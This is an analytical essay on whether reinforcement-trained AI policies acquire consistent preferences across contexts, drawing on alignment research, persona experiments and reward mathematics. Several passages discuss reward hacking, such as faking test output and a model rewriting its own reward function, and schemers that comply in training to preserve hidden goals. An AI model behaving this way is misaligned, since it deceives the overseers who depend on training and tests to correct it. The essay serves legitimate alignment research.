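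The same essay repeats a parody by Pope, in which someone argues that image generators secretly draw a llama in their early layers and then erase it, because there are many possible llamas and only one way to draw the requested picture directly. The number of possible llamas is irrelevant without an independent reason to expect one. *Two Tales* uses the parody against people who count the many goals a scheming AI might have, but it applies equally to counting the many ways preferences might vary.

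This doesn't show that trained policies have constant preferences. A bias toward simplicity would favour constant preferences only if they are simple for a network to represent, which is disputed, and the count can't settle that dispute. The compactness argument suggests that one scale is simpler than thousands of habits. The ice-cream essay replies that planning toward a distant goal needs an accurate model of causes and effects, while reacting to each state doesn't.

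### A goal in every episode

A better argument for the contextual view is about what useful work requires. *Two Tales* defines an outcome preference as a tendency to value some states of the world more than others because of their properties, such as containing more diamonds. The preference is context-independent if its content stays much the same across episodes. For example, a policy that values diamonds in one episode would also value them in the others.

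The essay accepts that training will produce policies that pursue goals. Its example is a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If someone puts the rat six steps away, it will probably walk six steps, so it makes sense to describe the rat as trying to reach the lever. By contrast, an ant with a certain parasite forages for food by day and climbs a blade of grass at night, where a grazing animal may eat it, and no single aim explains both activities.

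Arguments that capable AI systems must have stable goals often slide between two claims:

1. In every episode, there is some outcome that the policy pursues.
2. There is some outcome that the policy pursues in every episode.

Useful work requires only that claim 1 be true. An assistant can set reminders and plan around obstacles to get its user to a meeting next Thursday, and in another conversation it can investigate a scientific question with equal persistence. It doesn't need a further goal that it carries from one conversation to the next. Such a goal might even reduce its reward, because an assistant that wanted diamonds in every conversation would sometimes look for them when the user had asked for something else. Training would tend to correct this behavior wherever it appeared.

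One objection is that the assistant does have a constant aim, which is to do what its user asks. Whether this counts as a consistent preference depends on which outcomes are listed. The assistant's preferences vary with the request if the outcomes are "the meeting took place" and "the question has an answer", but not if the outcome is "the user got what they asked for". *Two Tales* allows for a standing rule of this kind but treats it as a way of choosing goals, not as a preference for some state of the world.

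A commenter made the same point about harmlessness. If training makes a model avoid harm in every conversation, then the model seems to prefer a world in which its actions cause no harm. The essay's reply was that avoiding harm could work as a filter. The model forms a goal from the request and considers only harmless ways to achieve it, without ever representing "my actions caused no harm" as a goal. The commenter doubted that it matters much whether a system rejects harmful options or never generates them, since it avoids harm either way. If preferences are patterns of choice, the commenter is right, and a reliable filter is a general preference. The essay's stricter definition requires the model to represent the outcome and be guided by it. That requirement matters for whether a model will make long-term plans to bring about an outcome, but less for whether its choices are consistent.

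An agent might also develop general preferences by protecting the ones it already has. It is more likely to get what it wants in one context if it keeps wanting it, so it has some reason to make that preference permanent. *Two Tales* replies that other reasons can outweigh this one. A person who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but usually doesn't because they also care about other things. An assistant trying to arrange a Thursday meeting because a user asked for it has little reason to keep trying after the user cancels.

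### Whether a simple training rule can produce a planner

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that Turner infers too much from the policy-gradient formula, because the policy it produces may plan and model the environment even though the formula does neither. He describes a machine with two levers, where the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. A network that receives no input learns a habit of pulling the left lever, as Turner would predict. If the rewards then switch, it keeps pulling the left lever until slow retraining changes its behavior.

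Gwern then considers a network with memory that receives its past rewards as input and trains on many such swaps. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other, even though its weights are now fixed. It has learned a procedure for finding out which lever gives reward. The training algorithm only strengthened actions that led to reward, but it produced an agent that tracks reward when circumstances change.

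This example refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce agents that pursue reward. Turner grants that reward can become an agent's target and denies only that this is the default. The network became flexible because the swaps occurred during training and a fixed habit lost reward whenever they did. Its flexible behaviour covers machines with two levers. Whether it would look for the rewarded option among ten levers, or in a task without levers, depends on how it generalises. The contextual view is compatible with a clever procedure that operates only in one kind of situation.

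Another critic argued that once a policy understands its situation well, it will get more reward by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will gradually favour the first approach. This is true only if reward and task success sometimes differ during training. If graders sometimes reward a convincing wrong answer over a correct one, a policy that aims at the grader's approval has an advantage over one that aims to be correct. Human feedback contains many such errors, so the objection has some force for language models.

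### Reward hacking

Language models have often earned reward in ways their developers didn't intend, for example by writing code that prints the expected test results instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many readers took it as proof that Turner was wrong. In a later essay, Turner replies that the term covers two things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. His argument concerned only reward optimisation, and in his view nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming.

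His main evidence is an experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to lead a model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is weaker support than it looks, because the experiment tested one model, much less capable than current ones, and rewriting the reward function is only the most blatant way of pursuing reward. A model could also choose every ordinary action because it expected a high score, and its behaviour might look the same as that of a model whose goal was to do the task well.

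A model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether it wants reward for its own sake either. If it writes that a step will earn a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how AI systems talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Turner concedes that nobody has a reliable way to distinguish these possibilities from a desire for reward itself.

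He also withdraws part of the original argument. In 2022 he reasoned that agents would not think about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen such thoughts. But language models have already read about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so they may have these thoughts from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. He would count himself wrong if a model trained in the ordinary way tried to influence the reward signal itself and, across varied tasks, chose more reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without more reward in over 70% of cases.

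### Preferences for things other than reward

Trained policies could have general preferences even if Turner is right. A robot that wants trash in the bin, in every building and on every day, has a general preference even though it does not value reward. Turner's own examples suggest a preference of this kind. He expects the robot's trash-related computations to become active in a broad range of situations, and in explaining why it leaves the button alone, he assumes that it cares now about whether trash will go in the bin later. An agent that lost interest in trash whenever it saw a button would not have that reason to leave the button alone.

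Turner also suggests how varied training could favour a general aim. If a policy trains on solving mazes and writing sonnets, both tasks strengthen any thought they have in common, while only the mazes strengthen computations specific to mazes. The common thought could be a desire for reward or a desire to do the assigned task well. Either could make the policy more consistent across contexts, although only a desire for reward would contradict his main claim.

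Valuing reward would not guarantee general preferences either. After training there is usually no reward to earn, and *Two Tales* points out that a policy that sought reward would need a wider idea of what counts as reward to keep pursuing it. It might count the contents of a file in a data centre, or human approval. Or it might pursue a high score wherever someone is visibly keeping score and follow old habits everywhere else. In the garden, where nobody is awarding points, this last kind of policy could fetch either the apple or the cake.

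## The case that pretraining and training history decide, not the reward

On the third view, the reward doesn't determine whether an AI's preferences are consistent across contexts. Many policies earn the same reward in training but choose differently elsewhere, so something else must determine which of them training produces. The candidates are the network's inductive bias (its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well), what it learned in pretraining (the early stage in which a language model learns to predict text), and the order in which it learned things afterwards.

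According to both this view and the contextual view, success in training proves little about new situations. But the contextual view predicts that preferences will stay tied to the contexts of training, and this view doesn't. An agent that ranked apple, bread and cake the same way in every room and garden would be compatible with this view, but the explanation would have to be something other than the reward.

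### Goals that fit the same record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formalize the problem by dividing situations into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each visited situation is the best one available. Changing the values of unvisited situations doesn't affect the rewards the agent received, so any shuffling of those values leaves the function in the set.

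Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end. An agent with either goal would be generally consistent, since it would want the same thing wherever the coin was. But the set also includes functions that reward the coin in some new levels and the end in others. Similarly, the record of the agent trained in the kitchen and the canteen is compatible with all six strict rankings of the three foods in the garden, and cake is above apple in three of them.

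Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set of goals consistent with training, which they call a simplification. On the third view, that set exists, but the goals in it are not equally likely. Counting contextual utility functions had the same weakness, because it also treated them all as equally likely.

A simplified calculation shows what an uneven draw does. Suppose that training can produce either a general policy or a contextual one, and that it acts as a filter on the two:

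odds after training = odds before training × (fit of the general policy ÷ fit of the contextual policy)

If both policies earn the same reward, the term in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. A network that begins with odds of four to one in favour of the general policy has an 80% chance of ending up with it. If a different pretraining had reversed those odds, the chance would be 20% under the same reward. Real training adjusts one network step by step rather than filtering a list of candidates, so the formula is only a guide. It still shows that the third view stops applying when the kitchen and the canteen share one hour in a single episode, because the term in brackets is then no longer 1 and the reward helps determine which policy the network ends up with.

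Chance can also matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews research in which fine-tuning the language model BERT (training it further on a smaller dataset) gave substantially different results depending on some of the starting weights and the order of the data.

### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motives an AI will have after training. Mallen restates it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model is about cognitive patterns, which are whatever inside the network drives its choices, such as a goal or a habit. When a pattern causes an action that earns reward, training strengthens the pattern, as in Turner's account. The pattern then has more influence on later behaviour, including in deployment, when people use the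 finished system. The patterns most likely to have that influence are those whose actions in training do most to get them selected.

A motive can gain influence this way even if it has nothing to do with the task. Consider an AI that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. Mallen describes three families of motive that would all lead it to write passing code:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward, or something close to it, such as continued influence over the AI's behaviour.
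- A schemer has some other long-term goal and wants influence in deployment as a means to it. It writes passing code so that training will preserve it.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives that happen to earn reward on the training tasks, such as typing in the answer a test expects or flattering the user.

If the fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge are each as good as they can be at earning selection, they behave almost identically during training. A developer who saw only the training record couldn't tell which of them had written the code. But they differ in consistency. The fitness-seeker and the schemer each have one goal that applies everywhere, while the kludge has motives that suit the training tasks and may conflict, or give no guidance, in other situations.

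In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen calls whatever decides between equally successful motives "implicit priors". One such prior may favour a single goal, because it is simpler than many and is reinforced in more circumstances. Another may work against schemers, which need extra reasoning to check that earning reward still serves their long-term goals. In training the answer is always yes, so the check never changes what the AI does, and the AI may gradually lose that reasoning and become a fitness-seeker.

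The argument from simplicity works only if a single goal reduces how much else the network has to learn or store. An AI that wants its code to pass still has to learn how to sort a list, handle dates and interpret a vague request. If wanting to pass makes none of this easier to learn, the goal is one more thing to store, and the fitness-seeker has little advantage over the kludge.

In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders expects reinforcement learning to favour models that seek reward within the current episode, but thinks what a model learned beforehand may favour longer-term aims. These aims could survive if reinforcement learning selects against them only weakly. Anders thinks models are more likely to end up seeking reward within the episode, but that this is not obvious.

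An AI's motives may also come from processes that don't depend on the training reward. Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. He also expects AI systems with better memory and communication to acquire motives from one another during deployment, much as people do from their culture.

### Characters learned before the reward

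The behavioural selection model leaves the origin of the priors largely unexplained. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer an answer for language models. They start from the fact that predicting text often requires modelling people. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to represent what both of them want. In pretraining it learns to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training, including reward training, refines one of these personas, the Assistant that users talk to, and makes it more likely to appear.

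On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training a network to answer a request in a certain way strengthens the traits of characters who would answer that way. The odds calculation applies again, with characters in place of policies.

This would explain why training on the same answer can have different effects. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostility in unrelated conversations, but this no longer happens if the user's prompt asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who plants flaws in code without being asked is probably malicious, whereas someone who does it on request is following instructions. A score that depended only on the code would be identical in both cases. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on stories about human characters, with no conversations in them, could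 transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant, which adds evidence that the Assistant shares something with other characters.

This account predicts fairly consistent preferences. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay the same, so the persona and the situation together predict what they do. If later training selects a character like this, its preferences should extend to situations where the model never received a reward.

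Marks and colleagues report an experiment that fits this prediction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose its task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the model systematically favoured the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave each result about a 50% chance. The model's training after pretraining hadn't taught it to write users' messages, but the Assistant's preferences still affected what it wrote in them. However, the preference appeared only after that training, so pretraining may explain how far it spread but doesn't by itself explain why the model had it.

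On this account, consistency should also break down when a model stops acting as the Assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model's internal activity away from the region that corresponds to the Assistant, and the model then behaves less like the Assistant. Asking a chatbot to repeat one word many times can eventually make it produce text resembling its pretraining documents, as though no character were speaking.

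A model might also switch characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and its answers would be the same either way. If it switched, neither character would be lying, but the system's behaviour would depend on a rule for choosing between them, and that rule might work badly outside training.

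More reward training could weaken the account. Marks and colleagues expect that a very large increase in later training would give a network more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more computing power than pretraining and distorts the model's existing persona.

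### Inherited inconsistency

A model that learned its characters from human writing may also have learned human inconsistencies. One is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. A model that does this has preferences that vary with wording.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where such biases come from. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on the two instruction datasets that developers had originally used for them, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. Models that shared a pretrained network had more similar biases than models that shared only fine-tuning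 data. The random seed made a small difference.

Fine-tuning still mattered. Before these swaps, it had moved T5's score for one reasoning bias from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1, and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text, though a comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral models supported the same conclusion. Because the experiment used example answers rather than rewards, it shows that a pretrained network's inconsistencies can persist through later training, but not that they would persist through reinforcement learning.

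### Whether the view predicts anything

The view that pretraining and training history decide an AI's preferences may seem to predict nothing, because it allows for general preferences, contextual ones and human-like inconsistency. If an agent fetches the apple in the garden, a proponent can say that its history favoured a single ranking, and if it fetches the cake, that its history didn't.

The persona account sometimes comes close to this. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits, who is knowledgeable but says no to simple arithmetic questions. Strings of nonsense can also make a model comply with harmful requests, which they compare to a story whose author is drunk. If sensible behaviour is taken as evidence of the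 character and strange behaviour as a poor portrayal of it, very little could count against the account. They say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any human or fictional character would be evidence against it, but admit that this is often hard to judge.

This view can be tested by choosing a model's training history first and predicting its choices from it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a pretrained Llama model on documents explaining why a model might have certain tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one copy's documents, the reason was that the model valued affordable things, and in the other's, that it valued American ones. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion,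 while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples were also consistent with a model having no preferences beyond cheese. The earlier documents determined how the preference spread, although their effects were weaker in copies that didn't get the cheese training.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the order of training data matters. They added short comments expressing a chosen set of values to about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a model. One version saw the comments throughout pretraining, and another saw them only near the end. Both versions were trained on the same text overall and then fine-tuned identically. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, the first version ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The second ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models that never saw the comments, and was about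 19 percentage points worse than the first at avoiding the risky option.

The models in this experiment had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the timing made no difference to how even smaller models ranked values. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples expressed the same persona as the comments. Neither this experiment nor the cheese experiment used reinforcement learning.

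In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the effect of training history mostly faded after researchers added reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, a second on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same further training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. On questions resembling the documents, the copies differed as expected. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the first two scored about the same, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

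This is evidence against the strong claim that early training fixes a model's values whatever comes later. It is weaker evidence against the third view as a whole, because the copies shared the same pretraining and differed only in documents added afterwards. The researchers also note that they may have used too few documents or added them too late. But other work suggests that values taught by description don't always generalise well. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), documents about a set of principles had inconsistent effects on the principles that later fine-tuning left out. The effects were weaker when the documents described those principles instead of demonstrating them.

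A more direct test would adapt Itzhak and colleagues' swap by varying models' training history while keeping the reward fixed, and vice versa. If the third view is right, choices in new situations should depend more on the history than on the reward. Brown (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predicts such choices from training history, but for reinforcement learning agents that have no pretrained characters.

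## What maximising one reward fixes and what it leaves open

The three views differ partly on what follows from the reward alone, and mathematics can settle that part. Even if training went perfectly, so that no other policy would earn a higher expected return, the reward would leave much of the consistency question open.

### One average, many separate problems

Suppose that each training episode takes place in a single context, c, which comes up with probability p(c). The expected return of a policy π is then

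J(π) = Σ_c p(c) · J_c(π)

where J_c(π) is the policy's average return in context c. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an early paper on designing rational agents, defines an agent's value across several environments in the same way, as a sum weighted by probability.

If the policy can tell the contexts apart and act differently in each, what it does in the kitchen has no effect on what it earns in the canteen. The maximum therefore splits into one problem per context:

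max J(π) = Σ_c p(c) · max J_c(π_c)

where π_c is the policy's behaviour in context c. The best policy is just the best kitchen behaviour joined to the best canteen behaviour. The best thing to do in the canteen is the same whether the canteen makes up half of training or a tenth. If the garden never comes up, its probability is zero, and everything the policy might do there is equally optimal.

Suppose an apple earns 2 and bread earns 1 in the kitchen, while bread earns 1 and cake earns 0 in the canteen. The best policy fetches the apple in the kitchen and the bread in the canteen. Adding 10 to every canteen reward raises bread to 11 and cake to 10, but the best policy stays the same. Although a canteen cake now earns five times as much as a kitchen apple, each episode takes place in only one room, so the policy never has to choose between them.

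### Why a constant drops out of the gradient

Real training stops short of the optimum, so the extra 10 points might still affect what the policy learns along the way. On average, they don't. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies each return by the adjustments that would make the episode's actions more likely. If every return in context c rises by a constant b(c), the extra term in the expected update for a choice in situation s is

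Σ_a π(a | s) · b(c) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(c) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b(c) · ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, so the probabilities cancel. The second works because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The same argument applies at each step of a longer episode. Lambert uses this identity to explain why developers can subtract a baseline from the return without changing the expected update.

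In the canteen, suppose the policy fetches bread with probability σ(m) and starts at m = 0, so it initially fetches bread half the time. Fetching bread changes m by 0.5 times the reward, and fetching cake changes it by −0.5 times the reward. With the original rewards of 1 for bread and 0 for cake, the average change is ½(0.5 × 1) − ½(0.5 × 0) = 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards gives the same average, ½(0.5 × 11) − ½(0.5 × 10) = 0.25. The individual changes are much larger, 5.5 up or 5 down, so learning is noisier. Subtracting a baseline removes that added noise.

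The constant cancels even if the kitchen and the canteen use the same network weights, as long as it doesn't depend on what the policy does. If the canteen gave 10 points for every step instead of once per episode, the policy could get more reward by taking longer, and it would learn to do so in training.

A more general version of this result limits what anyone can infer from a policy's choices. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that a change to the reward called potential shaping never alters which policies are optimal. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), which is zero for states that end the episode, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Setting Φ to −10 at the canteen's starting state therefore raises every canteen return by 10.

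*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses results of this kind to show how much of a reward function can be recovered from different sorts of data. Someone who watched an optimal policy forever could not tell whether its canteen rewards included the extra 10. Watching a policy that sometimes makes mistakes helps a little. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers policies that choose better actions more often, but not always. An observer who knows how sharply such a policy responds to reward can work out from the frequency of its choices how much greater the reward for an apple is than for bread in the kitchen, but not how a kitchen apple compares with a canteen cake.

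### Normalisation removes the scale as well

Many current language models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developer DeepSeek introduced. The policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each attempt's reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage takes the place of the return in the update. Subtracting the mean removes any constant, and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread, removes the scale. For groups of four attempts, in which the policy fetches the better food twice and the worse food twice, the results are:

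| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Canteen: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Canteen plus 10: 11, 11, 10, 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Canteen times 100: 100, 100, 0, 0 | 50 | 50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The algorithm makes the same updates in all three versions of the canteen. If the policy fetches bread on all four attempts, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on a system that operates mobile phones, describes discarding such groups, along with others whose success rate is too high or too low to be useful. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for reading documents, describes training on several kinds of task at once and relying on normalisation to keep their advantages comparable in size. Each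 advantage still measures only how an attempt did against other attempts at the same prompt.

Normalisation can also change trade-offs that designers wrote into the reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents on a reward that adds a score for the answer, between 0 and 1, to 0.25 times a score for finding useful documents. The researchers chose 0.25 so that a completely correct answer would always outrank a completely wrong one. Suppose two attempts at a question both score 0 for the answer, but score 0.4 and 0.6 for documents. Their rewards are 0.10 and 0.15, and normalisation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one answer had been wrong and the other right, with equal document scores. So whenever the answers are equally good, a bonus that the designers meant to be minor affects the update as much as correctness would, and the weight of document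 scores relative to correct answers varies across the training set.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. A constant added to every reward still cancels out, as it does with full normalisation, but the scale of the rewards affects the advantages. *GDPO* (2026) gives the example of one pair of attempts with rewards of 0 and 1 and another with rewards of 0 and 2. Full normalisation gives both pairs the same advantages. Without the standard deviation, the first pair gets −0.5 and 0.5, and the second gets −1 and 1.

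Reward scale matters most when contexts compete for the same part of the network. Suppose a policy must choose between an apple and bread without knowing whether it is in the kitchen or the canteen. The apple is worth 1 point more in the kitchen, the bread is worth 3 points more in the canteen, and the rooms come up equally often. Without normalisation, the policy learns to choose bread in both rooms. With full normalisation, the updates from the two rooms cancel out on average, so the policy doesn't move. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes normalising within each task to stop tasks with larger advantages from dominating the updates. But according to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), normalising can unintentionally favour some contexts over others when their rewards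 differ in scale or variance.

The scale of the rewards also matters if developers keep the penalty for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty and no normalisation, the best policy's odds of choosing A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model fetches bread and cake equally often and β is 1. The best policy fetches bread 73% of the time if bread's reward is 1 point higher than cake's, and 95% of the time if it is 3 points higher. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the policy, because the gap stays the same.

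### When the best policy goes in circles

In these examples the canteen's rewards changed without changing order. If the order varies by context, the best policy can have circular preferences. Suppose an agent trains in three places, each equally often:

- In the kitchen, it can fetch apple, which earns 1, or bread, which earns 0.
- In the canteen, it can fetch bread, which earns 1, or cake, which earns 0.
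- In the garden, it can fetch cake, which earns 1, or apple, which earns 0.

The best policy chooses apple over bread, bread over cake and cake over apple, and earns the full point in every episode. A policy that followed one ranking everywhere would lose the point in at least one of the three places, so it could average at most two-thirds of a point. If the policy started with consistent preferences, thorough training on this reward would remove them.

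Rewards can depend on context without causing this. If the reward for outcome o in context c has the form

R(o, c) = a(c) · u(o) + b(c), with a(c) greater than 0

then the best choice in every context is the one with the highest expected u. The context may stretch or shift the rewards, but it can't reorder them.

The usual way of training a reward model doesn't guarantee this form. The model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can score caution above frankness in medical conversations and frankness above caution in financial ones. Within a single prompt, its scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but comparisons taken from different prompts can form such a cycle. Users may want this variation, since good advice depends on the situation. Whether it is inconsistent depends on whether "a frank answer" counts as the same outcome in every context or a different one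 in each.

### When reward does produce consistency

Mathematically, training on a single reward gives an AI consistent preferences if the reward depends only on the outcome, training covers every choice in every context, and the policy is optimal. Suppose an apple earns a reward of 1, bread 0.75 and cake 0, wherever the agent fetches them. An optimal policy always takes the available food with the highest reward, so its choices in every context fit the same ranking of apple, then bread, then cake.

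The agent's trade-offs are also stable, provided training includes gambles. Offered bread for certain or an 80% chance of apple and a 20% chance of cake, it takes the gamble in both the kitchen and the canteen, because the gamble's average reward of 0.8 is higher than the reward for bread. Its preferences automatically satisfy the independence axiom because it maximises an average.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. Three foods (apple, bread and cake) form three pairs, and offering each pair in four places (kitchen, canteen, garden and street) gives twelve choices. An agent trained only to choose between apple and bread in the kitchen, and between bread and cake in the canteen, has seen two of them. It can maximise its training reward however it makes the other ten.

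Real policies also fall short of the optimum, so they can still choose inconsistently in situations that are rare in training or between options that earn nearly equal rewards.

### Which goals a reward can express

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis is about which goals a reward can describe, so even if it is true, it does not follow that training on a reward must produce an agent with a coherent goal.

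In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function represents them, and the reward for each new event can be the amount it adds to the history's utility. However, calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history.

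Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. If an event t comes before two possible futures, it may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), but it may not reverse it. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and discount γ such that

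u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every event t and later history h.

None of the five axioms requires the same preferences in every location. The circular reward in the kitchen, canteen and garden is a Markov reward as long as the agent can observe where it is, so by the theorem the goal it expresses satisfies all five axioms. Fetching an apple in the kitchen and fetching one in the garden are different events, so the preferences over events are not circular.

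Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, look for tasks that a designer can't express as a Markov reward for a learning agent to maximise. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but no Markov reward makes the four policies that each keep to one direction better than all the others.

A similar problem arises if Alice wants Bob to fetch the same food in the kitchen and the canteen but doesn't mind whether it is apple or bread. Fetching apple in both rooms has to earn more than fetching bread in the kitchen and apple in the canteen, so apple must earn more than bread in the kitchen. But fetching bread in both rooms also has to earn more than fetching apple in the kitchen and bread in the canteen, which requires the opposite. Alice therefore can't reward consistency itself one room at a time.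 She can reward a particular food, and Bob may become consistent as a result, but only because she chose the food.

Alice could reward this behaviour if Bob visited both rooms in one episode and the reward could depend on what he fetched earlier. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which give the reward a small memory, can produce orderings of policies that Markov rewards can't. Bowling and colleagues trace this type of failure to the fifth axiom, which Alice's preferences violate because what she wants in the second room depends on what happened in the first.

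A reward also can't express a task that depends on what Bob would do in places he never reaches. If Alice wants apple in the garden but no episode goes there, a policy that would fetch apple there earns the same reward as one that would fetch cake. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a preference a goal could include, since both policies produce the same histories. That is reasonable while Bob stays out of the garden, but a developer who plans to send him there has good reason to care which policy he learned.

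These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the proportion of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

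All of these results are about Alice's goal. Abel and colleagues assume that Bob maximises reward and set aside how reward affects his learning. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuit of it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the utility function is external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. A proof that a reward expresses a coherent goal is therefore no evidence that a policy trained on that reward will have the same goal in new situations.

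### The objection to a single number

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that one number can't capture everything an intelligent agent must balance. They are responding to Silver and colleagues' hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They propose giving agents a vector of rewards instead, with a separate number for each objective.

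Designers usually combine objectives with a weighted sum, but this can rule out the policy they want. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a cautious compromise scores 4 for each. A designer who wants neither score to be low would choose the compromise. But if the weights add up to 1, the compromise always gets a total of 4 and one of the other policies gets at least 5, so no weighted sum will select the compromise. A single number also can't represent some orderings, such as one in which any gain in safety outweighs every gain in speed.

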